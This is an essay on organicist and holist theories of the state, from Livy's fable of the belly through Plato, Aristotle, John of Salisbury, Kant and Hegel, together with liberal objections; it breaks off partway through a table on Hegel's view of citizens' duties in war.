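# Organicist theories of the state and the liberal critiques of political holism

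## What it means to put the community before its members

Organicism in political philosophy is the view that the members of a society or state are related to it as organs are to a living body. Versions of it appear from ancient Greece to the fascist states of the twentieth century, and many of its defenders have concluded from it that the community comes before its members. Political holism is the broader view that a political community is more than the sum of its members, whether or not it is compared to a body. Liberals have objected to both views, chiefly because they fear what a government may do to people in the name of the whole. How far this objection succeeds depends a good deal on what "comes before" means, and writers on both sides have used such phrases in at least four senses.

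### The belly and the members

A fable is among the oldest political uses of the comparison. The Roman historian Livy, in *Ab urbe condita* (translated 1912), sets it in the early Republic, when the plebeians, the common citizens of Rome, walked out of the city and camped on a hill nearby. The usual date is 494 BC, which Martorana (2026) gives in *Nemo aliquid ualet sine suis*, a study of the fable's Greek and Latin versions. Plutarch reports the plebeians' complaint in his life of Coriolanus. They said that anywhere in Italy would give them air, water and a place to be buried, and that Rome gave them nothing more except wounds and death in wars to defend the rich.

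In Livy's account, the senators worried about what would happen if a foreign war broke out in the meantime. They sent Menenius Agrippa, a good speaker of plebeian birth, who told the camp a story about a time when each part of the body had its own mind and voice. The other parts grew angry that they did all the work while the belly sat in the middle and enjoyed the results, so they agreed to starve it. The hands would carry no food, the mouth would accept none and the teeth would not chew. Soon the whole body was wasting away, and the rebels discovered that the belly had been feeding them too, returning as much as it took in, as blood sent through the veins.

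The story won the plebeians over, but they went home only after negotiating for magistrates of their own, the tribunes, who could protect them against the consuls. The law made tribunes inviolable and barred patricians, the hereditary upper class, from the office. In *No Leg to Stand on*, Bayona (2024) interprets the poor fit between the fable and the events around it as a warning to Livy's readers against simple lessons.

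The fable makes a more modest argument than its reputation suggests. Menenius's only reason for the members to feed the belly is that they will starve if they don't, and he never suggests that the body has a further good that outranks theirs. His weak step is to conclude from the members' need for a belly that they should feed this one on the present terms. A body has only one stomach, and a hand cannot leave to join another body. But the plebeians had just left, and according to Plutarch they thought they could live about as well elsewhere. Even people who need a senate can bargain over its share, as the plebeians did.

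### John of Salisbury's anatomy of the commonwealth

Medieval writers extended the comparison to the rest of the body. The English churchman John of Salisbury gave the fullest early version in the *Policraticus*, completed in 1159. The prince is the head of the commonwealth and the priesthood its soul. The senate is the heart; judges and provincial governors are the eyes, ears and tongue; officials and soldiers are the hands. Treasury officials are the stomach and intestines, which make the whole body ill if they hold on to too much. Farmers are the feet, to which John later adds craftsmen. He claimed to have found the scheme in a letter from Plutarch to the emperor Trajan. No such letter survives, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John of Salisbury* treats it as John's own invention.

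The belly fable appears here too, told by Pope Adrian IV. As in Rome, the teller belonged to the side that was living off the others. Adrian's friend John had told him what people were saying about the greed of the Roman Church, and had added some criticism of his own. Adrian laughed, thanked him, and answered with the fable. He concluded that rulers may be grasping, but they gather for others more than for themselves.

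Scholars disagree about how much John meant his scheme to keep people in their places. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry plays down the ranking and stresses cooperation. Some passages support this reading well, since John says that the higher members must shield the lower and that the feet deserve special care because they meet the most stones. But John's translator, Dickinson, notes that John gives ordinary people no way to make their views known to the government, and that he regards the arrangement of parts as fixed for ever by God. These readings can be combined, because a ruler can owe his subjects a great deal of care without owing them a say in government.

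John also argues, more harshly, that a prince should pluck out any member who offends against the faith or the public safety, as the Gospel tells a man to do with an offending eye. The prince should go further and destroy the member, so that, in Dickinson's English, "by the extermination of one, the soundness of all may be procured." John does not say whether "all" means all the other people or the one body to which the people belong. If he means the other people, this is a severe doctrine of punishment with nothing especially organic about it, but if he means the body, he is asking a person to die for the good of something that is not a person.

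The comparison of the state to a body does not always favour the head. John of Salisbury says the limbs must obey the prince only as long as he does not violate religion. He argues elsewhere that a member who fails to act against a tyrant wrongs the whole body, though scholars dispute whether he meant to recommend killing tyrants. The same comparison supports both obedience and resistance, which suggests that it does not determine by itself which one members owe.

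### Four claims in one comparison

Comparing citizens to parts of a body is attractive because four claims are easy to accept about a hand. A hand cut off from the body soon stops being a working hand. The body is a single thing that can do what no hand can, such as run or digest. We look after a hand mostly for the sake of the person it belongs to. And if it turns gangrenous, a surgeon may remove it without wronging it. Anyone who agrees that citizens are like hands has accepted all four claims about citizens, but each is open to dispute when applied to people and needs its own argument.

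| Claim | What it holds | An everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim of dependence | People cannot become or remain fully human without a community. | A child learns to talk only from people who already talk. |
| Claim of a distinct whole | The community is a real thing with properties that its members taken singly do not have. | A choir can sing a four-part chord, and no singer in it can. |
| Claim of priority in value | The community's good counts for its own sake and ranks above the good of its members. | A family keeps the old firm going for the firm's sake, though each of them would be happier if they sold it. |
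| Claim of priority in authority | The community, or the state acting for it, may override or sacrifice its members for its own ends. | A school expels a pupil it knows to be innocent, to protect its good name. |

The claims in the table do not form a sequence in which each one leads to the next.

Suppose a child is raised by a series of nurses who never meet, and learns from one to talk, from another to share and from a third to keep promises. The child could not have managed without them, yet they are only several individuals and do not form a further entity with a character of its own. So dependence on others does not establish that there is a distinct whole. An organicist may reply that the nurses could teach the child to talk only because they shared a language, and that a language belongs to a community rather than to any one person. That may well be right, but it is a separate argument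 about what languages are, and it does not follow from the child's dependence on others.

A whole can be distinct from its parts without being more valuable than they are. A traffic jam can be three miles long, though no car in it is, and it can creep backwards along a motorway while every car in it moves forwards. The jam is real and delays people, but nobody thinks it has a good of its own, still less one that ranks above the good of the drivers. A whole needs something more than existence before its welfare can count, and organicists have differed over whether that is a purpose, a will, a life or even a capacity to feel.

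A community's greater value also does not establish its authority over its members. Imagine someone who believes that the survival of a Gaelic-speaking village matters for its own sake, and matters more than the convenience of the families who live there. She may urge them to stay and think less of them if they go, yet still deny that the council may forbid them to leave or punish parents who bring up their children in English. To derive the council's right from her belief, she would need a premise about who may compel whom, which no ranking of goods contains.

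One can also argue for nearly unlimited authority without taking any of these steps. Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, gave the sovereign almost absolute power and defended it by appeal to the subjects' own interest in staying alive. His example is a reason to be wary of the common assumption that belief in a social whole and belief in a strong state always go together.

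Definitions of organicism often combine two claims. Jones (1967), in *The organic theory of the state*, a thesis on Plato, John of Salisbury and the British philosopher Bernard Bosanquet, describes the theory as holding that the part is "not only subordinate to the whole, but cannot exist apart from it." This fairly reports what organicists have believed, but subordination and inability to exist apart are different relations, and a reader who meets both in one sentence may not notice that only one has come with an argument. Jones sees a related strain in the theory, which holds that the state can survive the amputation of some members but that the members have no existence outside the state.

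Liberal critics can make the same mistake in reverse if they infer, from the fact that no state may sacrifice an innocent citizen, that the citizen could have become a person without a community.

Each argument, whether Plato's or a fascist minister's, can be examined by asking which of the four claims it starts from, which it reaches, and how it gets from one to the other. Aristotle's argument that the city is prior to the individual, which also uses the example of a severed hand, is an early case where the answer is disputed. A critique can be examined by asking which of the claims it undermines. Two recent philosophers, Charles Taylor and Philip Pettit, have drawn similar distinctions.

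### Three kinds of individualism

The opponents of holism need sorting too, because "individualism" covers at least three positions, and they answer different questions.

Atomism, the view that people have their essential capacities independently of any society, directly contradicts the claim of dependence. Its best-known image comes from Hobbes, who proposed to consider men as if they had sprung out of the earth like mushrooms and matured without any engagement to each other.

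Normative individualism is the view that institutions can be justified only by what they do for individuals. It contradicts the claim of priority in value but is compatible with the claim of dependence. A teacher may believe that schools shape even children's deepest habits and still judge a school entirely by how its pupils fare. Many liberals accept both normative individualism and the claim of dependence, so they can agree with an organicist who proves that human beings are thoroughly social.

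Methodological individualism is the view that we should explain social events by the actions, beliefs and situations of individuals. Heath's (2024) Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Methodological Individualism*, traces the doctrine to the German sociologist Max Weber and illustrates it with an example from the economist Friedrich Hayek. One person walks through a wood by the easiest route and flattens the undergrowth a little. The next person finds that route slightly easier and takes it, and after enough walkers there is a path that nobody planned. This explanation refers only to individuals and their choices. It does not settle whether the path is worth keeping, or whether anyone may fine a walker who strays from it.

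Weber called it a "tremendous misunderstanding" to think that an individualistic method implies individualistic values. Two examples from the encyclopedia article *Holism and Individualism in History and Social Science* support him. Hobbes, in effect a methodological individualist, favoured something near absolutism, while Maurice Mandelbaum, a methodological holist, would have rejected the rule of "impersonal entities" over people. The method does not require atomism either. Heath explains that an atomist needs a complete account of human psychology before bringing in society, whereas Weber's method allows that the beliefs and motives it appeals to may be thoroughly social.

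### The main authors in order

The dates after each name are those of the author's life. The work is the one that matters most here.

- Plato (c. 428–348 BC), *Republic*, and Aristotle (384–322 BC), *Politics*: the city as a whole made of parts.
- John of Salisbury (c. 1115–1180), *Policraticus*, 1159.
- Thomas Hobbes (1588–1679), *Leviathan*, 1651: the state as an artificial person that individuals make by agreement.
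- Jean-Jacques Rousseau (1712–1778), *The Social Contract*, 1762: the general will, meaning the will of a community directed at its common good, as distinct from the sum of private wants.
- G. W. F. Hegel (1770–1831), *Philosophy of Right*, 1821.
- Herbert Spencer (1820–1903), "The Social Organism", 1860: society as an organism, from a defender of the individual against the state.
- Bernard Bosanquet (1848–1923), *The Philosophical Theory of the State*, 1899, and his critic L. T. Hobhouse (1864–1929), *The Metaphysical Theory of the State*, 1918.
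- Giovanni Gentile (1875–1944) and Benito Mussolini (1883–1945), "The Doctrine of Fascism", 1932.
- Karl Popper (1902–1994), *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, 1945.
- Isaiah Berlin (1909–1997), "Two Concepts of Liberty", 1958.
- John Rawls (1921–2002), *A Theory of Justice*, 1971, and Robert Nozick (1938–2002), *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, 1974.
- Charles Taylor (born 1931), "Atomism", 1979, and Philip Pettit (born 1945), *The Common Mind*, 1993.

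## Plato and Aristotle on the city as a whole made of parts

### The painted statue

In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates leads a conversation about whether a just person is better off than an unjust one. To help answer this, he designs a good city, because he expects justice to be larger and easier to see there than in one person. Farmers and craftsmen supply what the city needs, while a class of guardians rules and defends it. The guardians own no land, houses or gold and live on what the other citizens give them.

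In the fourth book of the *Republic*, Adeimantus objects that this does not make the guardians very happy. He says the city is really theirs, yet they get less out of it than ordinary people do and sit in it like hired soldiers on garrison duty. Socrates strengthens the objection by adding that the guardians get no pay beyond their food, so they cannot take a trip of their own or buy presents for their mistresses. He then answers that it would not surprise him if they turned out to be very happy anyway, but that he was aiming at "the greatest possible happiness of the city as a whole", not the special happiness of one class.

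Socrates compares himself to someone painting a statue. A bystander objects that the painter has made the eyes black, when the most beautiful part should have the most beautiful colour, purple. The painter can fairly reply that purple eyes would not look like eyes, and that the bystander should check whether giving each part what suits it has made the whole beautiful.

Plato's comparison of the city to a painted statue explains how a more splendid part can make the whole worse. But a statue's eyes have no interests, so the painter can make them black without considering what he owes them, whereas a guardian who has no house of his own misses something he could have enjoyed.

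Socrates gives another argument in the same passage that does not depend on the statue analogy. He says he could dress the farmers in robes and gold and let the potters lie drinking by the fire, with both working only when they liked, but then the city would have no real farmers or potters. A bad cobbler does the city little harm, but guardians who only look like guardians ruin it for everybody. This is an argument about consequences, and a reader who thinks that only individuals matter could accept it.

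### The hurt finger

In the fifth book of the Republic, Plato's Socrates says that the greatest good for a city is whatever binds it together and makes it one, and that the greatest evil is whatever splits it into many. Citizens are united when they feel joy and grief at the same births and deaths, and divided when the same event delights some of them and crushes others. So in the best city, the largest number of people say "mine" and "not mine" about the same things.

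Socrates says that such a city is most like a single person. When someone hurts a finger, the whole system of body and soul feels it, and we say the person has a pain in the finger. In the same way, a well-governed city will call a suffering citizen its own and share the pain.

Socrates means to bring this about by abolishing the private family among the guardians. They will have partners and children in common, and none of them will know whose child is whose. Each will therefore treat any other guardian as a brother, mother or daughter. They will have little to sue each other over, since they will own nothing except their bodies. Socrates sees no danger that the rest of the city will quarrel if the guardians do not.

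The comparison of a citizen to a finger is weak in one respect, because an injured finger feels nothing itself and only the man feels the pain. When a soldier dies in Plato's city, many people each feel their own grief, and Socrates never identifies anyone besides them who grieves. He describes widespread sympathy among the members. That sympathy may well make the city more unified than its neighbours, but it does not give the city feelings or a welfare besides those of the people in it.

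### Whose happiness is the city's happiness?

Plato's readers still disagree about what the happiness of the whole city consists in. Karl Popper thought Plato's rulers pursued the unity of an organism, regardless of what happened to individual citizens. The classical scholar Gregory Vlastos held that the city's good is just the good of all its citizens taken together. On his view, a potter must contribute to the city only because he can't be as happy as possible without contributing to other people's happiness.

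The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato's Ethics and Politics in The Republic* gives evidence against both Popper's and Vlastos's readings. Popper's would be surprising in a book that sets out to show that the just person is happy, and where Socrates argues early on that a ruler's task is to benefit the ruled. Vlastos's fits badly with the passages that treat the city's unity as the good at which rulers aim. The entry favours a mixed reading, which it credits to Donald Morrison. On this reading, the good of the city and the good of each citizen can be specified independently, but in the ideal city they coincide. If the citizens did not see themselves as parts serving the city, neither they nor the city would be as happy as possible.

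Two other studies reach similar conclusions. *Plato on the Good of the City-state in the Republic* concedes to Popper that Plato restricts freedom severely, but denies that his city is a super-entity with a good separate from that of its citizens. The chapter *Plato* (2022), in the book *Diagnosing Social Pathology*, draws what it calls a weak holism from the *Republic*. On this view, a society can be ill even if none of its members is, because the fault may lie in how it has arranged its institutions. For example, a hospital may have excellent doctors but a rota that leaves nobody on duty at night. But anything good or bad for the society must also be good or bad for some of the people in it.

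The mixed reading seems the best of these, because Plato repeatedly mentions benefits to individuals, which Popper's reading would not require. After calling unity the greatest good, Socrates says it will spare the guardians lawsuits, debts, flattering the rich, and the worry of feeding a household. He then returns to Adeimantus's complaint and says that the guardians will live better than Olympic victors, since their prize is the safety of the whole city, along with public upkeep for themselves and their children and honour while they live.

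On this reading, Plato accepts that the city is a whole distinct from its members but has little need to claim that its good matters more than theirs, since the two never diverge. This depends on his assumption that people do best when their city is most united, yet many people have done badly in very united cities. If the two goods did diverge, the statue passage suggests that Socrates would side with the whole. He says there that the guardians must be "constrained and persuaded" to be the best craftsmen at their own work, and that each class will then get whatever share of happiness its nature allows.

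### Aristotle's severed hand

Aristotle, who spent nearly twenty years in Plato's school, the Academy, gives a more compact argument for putting the city first. In the *Politics*, he begins with a short history. Men and women, and masters and slaves, form households; households form villages; and several villages form a city, or *polis*, large enough to be more or less self-sufficient. The city comes into existence so that people can live, and continues so that they can live well. Aristotle argues that humans are more political than bees because other animals' voices signal only pleasure and pain, while people can talk about what is just.

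Aristotle then claims that the city is prior by nature to the household and to each individual. Panayides (2024), in *On the Priority of the Aristotelian Polis over the Individual*, reconstructs the argument in eight steps, roughly as follows.

1. A thing's function, and its capacity to perform it, make it the kind of thing it is. Whatever loses the function keeps only the name.
2. A part can perform its function only while it belongs to a working whole.
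3. When a human body dies, for example, its hand is a hand in name only, like the hand of a statue.
4. So a whole is necessarily prior by nature to its parts.
5. The city is a whole.
6. The individual is a part of it.
7. An individual cut off from the city is not self-sufficient, and so is like a part cut off from its whole.
8. So the city is prior by nature to the individual.

"Self-sufficient" in step 7 means able to fulfil the function of a human being, rather than able to find food. Panayides explains that Aristotle takes this function to be an active life of reason and virtue, and thinks people find the conditions for such a life only in a city. Aristotle says that someone who cannot live with others, or has no need to, is "either a beast or a god".

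Aristotle does not state steps 5 and 6, and scholars disagree sharply about them. Míguez Barciela (2024), in *Política 1252a-1253a*, draws on the *Metaphysics* to defend them. There Aristotle distinguishes a heap from a genuine whole. Grains of sand merely lie together, but the syllable "sa" has an order, and changing that order destroys the syllable. She argues that a city is like the syllable because it has a common aim. Military allies, trading partners, and even families who intermarry and live inside the same wall do not make a city. The Oxford scholar C. C. W. Taylor, whom she quotes, calls Aristotle's thesis that a person is related to the city as part to whole an "aberration".

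The syllable supports the claim of a distinct whole, but it causes trouble for step 2. An "s" is still an "s" without an "a" after it, and Aristotle himself says in the *Metaphysics* that the definition of a syllable must mention its letters. So some genuine wholes have parts that do not depend on them. To reach step 8, he needs citizens to be more like hands than letters, and someone who doubts organicism will want him to prove that they are.

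### Philoctetes on his island

Much depends on what "prior by nature" means. In the *Metaphysics* Aristotle says that one thing is prior to another in this way if it can be without the other while the other cannot be without it. Michail Peramatzis, whose account Panayides adopts, points out that "be" may mean either "exist" or "be what it is". That gives two definitions:

- **Priority in existence:** X is prior to Y exactly when Y cannot exist without X existing, but X can exist without Y existing.
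- **Priority in being:** X is prior to Y exactly when Y cannot be what Y is without X being what X is, but X can be what X is without Y being what Y is.

David Keyt, who takes Aristotle to mean priority in existence, raised the best-known objection to the argument. In Sophocles' play, Philoctetes is a Greek warrior whose comrades abandon him on a desert island on the way to Troy because of a festering wound. Ten years later they discover that they need his bow and come back for him. If the city is prior in existence to the individual, Philoctetes ceased to be a human being when the ships left and presumably became one again when they returned, which is absurd. Panayides compares him to an out-of-work cobbler, who is still a cobbler.

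Fred Miller replies with a distinction from Aristotle's *On the Soul*, and Panayides adopts his reply. A child is able to learn grammar, a man who has learned it but is asleep knows it in a fuller sense than the child, and he knows it more fully still when he wakes and uses it. Similarly, Philoctetes could acquire virtue as a boy, has acquired it as a man, and would exercise it among other people. Alone on the island he cannot exercise it, but he still has it, so he is still a human being by Aristotle's own standard.

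This is a good defence of Philoctetes, but it makes him much less like a severed hand, which loses its ability to grip. It also works best for someone who grew up in a city and then lost it. A child who survived alone on the island would have only the bare capacity to learn, and Aristotle's claim that people need a community looks strongest for such a child. The argument is better evidence that people need a community to become fully human than that they need one to stay fully human.

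Panayides concludes that Aristotle must mean that the city is prior in being to its members. A city that loses one member can still be what it is, a community in which people are able to fulfil their nature, but a member without the city cannot be what he is, in that he cannot exercise his capacity for noble action. Panayides observes that Aristotle calls a severed hand a hand in name only, but says of an isolated man only that he is not self-sufficient.

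Panayides also draws on Aristotle's view that things consist of matter and form. The citizens are the matter of a city and its constitution is the form, and since Aristotle also treats the city as something people make, it resembles a house more than an animal. A citizen who leaves a city survives, as a brick does when it is taken out of a wall. But Aristotle also insists that the city exists by nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Naturalism* describes the difficulty of reconciling this with his praise for the lawgiver who first founded a city, since in his theory a thing exists either by nature or by craft.

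Comparing the city to a house explains how Philoctetes can still be a man outside the city, but it weakens the conclusion that the city is prior to the individual. A brick lying in a field is still fully a brick, so a house has no priority in being over its bricks. Panayides admits that the comparison is imperfect, and answers that a house and a city belong to different categories and that Aristotle warned against expecting exactness in politics. But he must still take "be what it is" to mean one thing for the hand, which stops being a hand, and something milder for the man, who stops flourishing. In the milder sense, the priority claim is plausible, and it amounts to the claim that the individual depends on the city.

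The asymmetry that both definitions require faces a further problem. A city can lose any one of its citizens, but not all of them. Similarly, a citizen can usually do without any one city, provided that another will take him in. Aristotle, who came from the north of Greece, founded his school in Athens as a foreigner. The city is prior if we compare one citizen with cities in general, but the citizen is prior if we compare one city with citizens in general.

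Kamtekar and Reid (2024), in *Aristotle's Social and Political Philosophy*, suggest a more cautious reading, on which the city is prior to the individual as a whole is prior to a functional part, because without the city the individual would not be a citizen. This is certainly true of Philoctetes, alone on his island. But few people would conclude that a team matters more than its goalkeeper because nobody can be a goalkeeper without a team, and the city's priority in this sense likewise need not make it matter more than the individual.

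### Whether the city's good ranks higher

People's need for a city does not by itself give the city priority in value. If anything, it suggests that the people have priority, since a city that exists so that they can live well seems to get its importance from their lives.

Panayides notes that Richard Kraut finds the relevant sense of "prior" in a passage of Aristotle's *Categories*. In that passage, the better and more honoured thing counts as prior, though Aristotle remarks that this is perhaps the least proper use of the word. If Kraut is right, Aristotle is directly asserting priority in value. The example of the severed hand then does not support his claim, because the hand's loss of function when severed does not show that the body is better than the hand.

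Two other passages in Aristotle seem to support organicism better. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he says that securing the good for one person is worthwhile but that doing so for a nation or city is "nobler and more divine" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Political Theory*). In the last book of the *Politics*, he says that citizens should not think they belong to themselves, because they all belong to the city and each is a part of it.

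The sentence from the *Ethics* does not commit Aristotle to the view that a city has a good of its own. He introduces it by supposing that the good is the same for an individual and for a city. He is comparing one person's good life with the good lives of a whole population, and one can think it finer to save a town than to save a man without believing that the town has a separate good. The passage about belonging is harder to explain away. In it, Aristotle wants the city to educate children in common instead of leaving each father to teach his own as he likes, but the reason he gives is general: care for a part naturally looks to care for the whole.

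These passages contrast with Aristotle's attack on the *Republic* in the second book of the *Politics*, where he denies that the more united a city is, the better. He argues that a city is by nature a plurality of different kinds of people. If it grows more and more united, it turns into a family, then into something like a single person, and is no longer a city. Whatever is good for a thing ought to preserve it, but this increasing unity destroys the city. A city is also more self-sufficient than a family, and a family more than an individual, so anyone who values self-sufficiency should prefer less unity to more. Aristotle later compares Plato's mistake to turning a harmony into a unison, or a rhythm into a single beat.

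Aristotle also doubts that Plato's measures would produce even the unity they aim at. When all the guardians call the same boy "mine", "all" may mean each person separately or everyone together. If they claim him together, each of a thousand guardians has only a thousandth share in him, and people take least care of what they share with the most others. Aristotle thinks it better to be somebody's real cousin than a son in Plato's fashion. Common property would also remove the pleasure of owning things, and nobody could be generous with possessions that already belonged to everyone.

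Aristotle ends this criticism with the remark that bears most directly on priority in value. He complains that Plato takes happiness away from the guardians and yet says that the lawgiver should make the whole city happy. Aristotle argues that a whole cannot be happy unless all, most, or some of its parts are. An even number can be the sum of odd ones, as ten is of three and seven, but a city cannot be happy if everyone in it is miserable.

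Aristotle's criticism of Plato is unfair, because Socrates does go on to say that the guardians are happy. Plato's translator Paul Shorey calls the objection captious and points out that Aristotle later borrows Plato's answer to it. But the objection is strong evidence against reading Aristotle himself as a believer in a civic good apart from the good of persons. Even so, his condition for a happy city can be met if only "some of its parts" are happy. The best constitution he describes denies citizenship to farmers and craftsmen, and his city could meet that condition while most of the people living there were unhappy.

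### The charge of totalitarianism

In 1990 the philosopher Jonathan Barnes charged Aristotle with an implicit totalitarianism. The charge is understandable, because if citizens belong to the city as its parts, and the city exists to make their lives good, then the city may take an interest in almost everything they do. Míguez Barciela accepts much of this as a reading of Aristotle. She argues that an individual in his city is no more sovereign than a hand or a foot, and should have no interests of his own, because otherwise the body could not function. She adds that such a community would suffocate a modern person, although a Greek needed it to feel that he was who he was. Miller (2022), in *Supplement to Aristotle's Political Theory*, reports a related complaint from liberal theorists that Aristotle's principle of community cedes too much authority to the state.

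The claim that citizens should have no interests of their own goes further than Aristotle's text allows. He says that nature gave people self-love for a purpose, and that only an excess of it deserves blame. He wants most property to stay private, with owners freely sharing its use. Kamtekar and Reid also stress that he thinks of political rule as rule over free people, in which equals take turns governing and obeying, and that he counts a constitution correct only if it aims at the common advantage. These are serious differences from a totalitarian state, although only a leisured male minority takes turns governing.

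Panayides declines to settle the question and says, reasonably, that the priority argument cannot settle it alone. On his reading, that argument shows only that people need a city. Barnes's critics cannot easily find a limit on the city's powers in Aristotle. Aristotle defends the family and private property against Plato by arguing that Plato's scheme would not work and would leave people less generous and less happy, but he never says that a city has no right to try it.

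Aristotle comes closest to claiming that the whole has priority in authority over its parts when he discusses ostracism, the exile of a man because he has become too powerful, whether or not he has done anything wrong. In the third book of the *Politics* he allows that the argument for it has a certain political justice. He says that a painter will not give a figure a foot that is out of proportion, however beautiful, and a chorus master will not keep a singer who drowns out the rest. He would prefer a lawgiver to arrange the city so that it never needs ostracism, and he complains that cities have mostly used it for party purposes. He also makes an exception for a man of outstanding virtue, whom the others should obey rather than banish.

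## Hegel's state as an organism that makes its members free

### Kant's tree and watch

Plato's statue painter and Aristotle's chorus master both adjust the parts to suit the whole, without having to consider what the whole does for the parts. In a living body, the whole also serves the parts. The German philosopher Immanuel Kant explained this difference in his *Critique of Judgement* (1790), and his explanation changed what comparing a state to a body could mean.

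Kant asks what leads us to see some natural things as if they had a purpose. He provisionally answers that such a thing is both cause and effect of itself, and gives a tree as an example. A tree produces other trees of its kind. It also produces itself by growing, turning what it takes from outside into its own material. Its parts also depend on one another, since the tree grows the leaves but will die if repeatedly stripped of them.

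Each part of a watch, like each part of a tree, is there for the sake of the others. In the watch, this is because the watchmaker had the whole in mind when he shaped each part. But unlike the parts of a tree, the wheels of a watch do not make one another, and a watch cannot replace a missing part or repair itself. Kant concludes that in an organism every part is both an end and a means. He treats this as a principle to guide our study of living things, and says we cannot know whether purposes really produced them.

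Kant applies the idea to politics in a footnote. He approves of the word "organisation" for the recent transformation of a great people into a state. His translator thinks he meant the United States. In such a whole, Kant writes, "every member should surely be purpose as well as means". Each member helps make the whole possible, and the idea of the whole determines each member's place and function.

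The parts of Plato's statue serve the whole but get nothing from it. If citizens were like those parts, a ruler could justify any use of them by showing that the whole needed it, but if they are also ends, he must show what the state does for them as well.

In Kant's definition of an organism, each part is both a means and an end, but a leaf is an end only in the sense that the rest of the tree sustains it. A slave estate could meet that standard, because the slaves keep the estate going and the estate feeds the slaves. Kant plainly wants more than this for citizens, but he gets it from his ethics, which forbids treating people merely as means, rather than from his account of organisms. Anyone who hopes to protect citizens by comparing the state to an organism therefore needs a separate reason why people matter.

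### From freedom to the state

Hegel's *Philosophy of Right* (1821) argues for the organic state on the basis of freedom. The book consists of short numbered sections, many followed by longer Remarks that Hegel wrote himself. After his death, an editor supplied Additions from students' lecture notes. The Additions contain many of the best-known phrases, but they are weaker evidence of Hegel's views than the text he published.

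Hegel thinks people are fully free only when they pursue ends they can recognise as reasonable and have institutions in which to pursue them. Being left alone to do what they like is not enough, because their wants may be whims and because some ends depend on institutions. Someone who wants to be a judge, for example, cannot be one in a place without courts, even if nobody interferes with her.

The family provides part of what freedom requires, since its members act for one another, but they do so from feeling and without a clear view of their common end. Civil society, Hegel's name for the sphere of work, trade and private rights, provides another part by letting people choose their occupations and follow their own interests. A baker pursuing his own interest need not intend to feed his neighbours, and he does so largely through a necessity that nobody planned. A Corporation, Hegel's term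 for a body such as a trade association, brings him a little closer to freedom by giving him an aim that he shares with others.

Hegel thinks the state completes what family and civil society begin, because in it citizens can know the common good and pursue it deliberately. He calls the result "concrete freedom". In section 260 he says that it requires private interests to develop fully and have their rights recognised, and people to make the common interest their aim of their own accord. According to an Addition, habit hides from us how much we owe to this arrangement. When we walk the streets safely at night, we do not notice the particular institutions that make us safe.

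Hegel concludes from this, in section 258, that the state is an end in itself, that it has "supreme right against the individual", and that the individual's highest duty is to belong to it. He thinks people who reject this conclusion confuse the state with civil society. They suppose the state exists to protect property and personal freedom, which he argues would make membership optional. He praises Rousseau for founding the state on the will but faults him for starting from the separate wills of individuals, because this reduces the state to a contract. He traces the Terror of the French Revolution to that mistake.

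It is wrong to claim that membership must be optional if the state exists only for the sake of individuals. The law makes drivers wear seat belts for their own good, and someone could similarly hold that the state exists only for the sake of individuals and that nobody may opt out of it.

Hegel has a better reason for calling the state an end in itself. A violinist who loves quartets wants to play with the other three players for its own sake, not as a means to something else. If living under shared laws that we understand and support is likewise part of being free, and not just a means to freedom, then anyone who values freedom has reason to value the state for its own sake. This goes beyond the claim of dependence and some way towards the claim of priority in value. But the violinist's love of playing does not make the quartet more important than its players or give it a right to stop her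 from leaving.

Hegel's account also makes the state's standing conditional. He bases the state's supreme right on the freedom that becomes real in it, so a state that did not make people free would seem to have no such right. He does little with this condition. According to the Addition to section 258, any mature modern state has the essentials of a state, whatever its defects, just as a criminal or an invalid is still a living man, which makes the condition very easy to meet. The same Addition describes the state as the march of God in the world. Hobhouse and later Popper attacked Hegel for language of this kind, and Walter Kaufmann answered Popper.

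### Organs of the constitution

John of Salisbury's organs were mostly groups of people. In section 269, Hegel instead identifies the organism of the state with its constitution, and its members with the three powers of government. The legislature lays down general rules, the executive applies them to particular cases, and the crown makes the final decision. In a stable constitution, though, the king "has often no more to do than sign his name", as Hegel puts it in another Addition.

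Hegel regards the separation of these powers as a guarantee of public freedom, but he thinks its usual defenders have misunderstood it. They treat each power as an evil that the others must restrain. He argues that powers separated in this way must come into conflict, until the state breaks up or one power subdues the rest. In the French Revolution, he says, the legislature and the executive each absorbed the other at different times.

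This changes the meaning of Menenius's fable of the belly, which Hegel mentions twice. In the Addition to section 269, he uses it to warn that the whole will perish if any part of the constitution becomes autonomous. In the Addition to section 276, the belly itself asserts its independence, and the body sacrifices and absorbs it. The lesson now applies to people in high places as well. Hegel complains that under feudalism public offices were private property, so that the state was more an aggregate than an organism. He also objects to the sale of army commissions in England.

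Whether the state's organs are offices or people matters a great deal. A government can close a customs board and give its work to the treasury without wronging the board, because a board has no life to lose. Its clerks may have a grievance, but a pension can largely settle it. Removing a toe in surgery is a fair comparison for this kind of reform, but a very poor one for executing a citizen.

Still, Hegel's choice of organs does not fully protect citizens. The Addition to section 276 includes classes and Corporations in what the whole absorbs, and these consist of people with livelihoods. The Addition to section 258 describes single individuals as only "moments", or dependent aspects, of a power that exists in its own right. Section 258 itself sets the right of the state against the individual, who is not an organ of the constitution. We therefore have to rely on Hegel's remarks about citizens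 themselves to learn what they owe.

### What a citizen may have to give up

Hegel gives citizens much of the freedom that Plato withheld. He objects that Plato's guardians assign people their occupations, and insists that individuals must choose their own. In his discussion of civil society, he says more generally that Plato's state denies the principle of subjective freedom its right.

Hegel also holds, in the Remark to section 261, that people must find their own interest and satisfaction in doing their duty. They have duties to the state only in proportion to their rights against it, so slaves, who have no rights, have no duties. This requirement rules out the slave estate, which Kant's definition of an organism allowed.

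Hegel's reasons for caring about private satisfaction vary in strength. In the Addition to section 265, he accepts the common saying that the state exists for the happiness of its citizens, and explains that the state is insecure if they are not content. Even a tyrant could accept this reason, since it appeals only to the state's stability. Hegel goes further in the Remark to section 261, where he calls a person's particular interest essential and attacks moralists who think it discreditable.

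Hegel also requires the state to act by law. He distinguishes sovereignty from despotism, in which the will of a monarch or a mob replaces law. On his account, therefore, a ruler may not destroy an innocent person just because it would be convenient for the whole.

War changes the terms, as the table shows. The numbers are those of sections in the *Philosophy of Right*.

| What the citizen has | In ordinary times | When the state's independence is in danger |
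|---|---|---|
| Choice of work | Individuals choose for themselves (262, Addition). | All citizens must answer the call to defend the state (326). |
| Private interests | The state may steer them towards common aims but should not suppress them (261, 278). | They give way to the survival of the state (324). |
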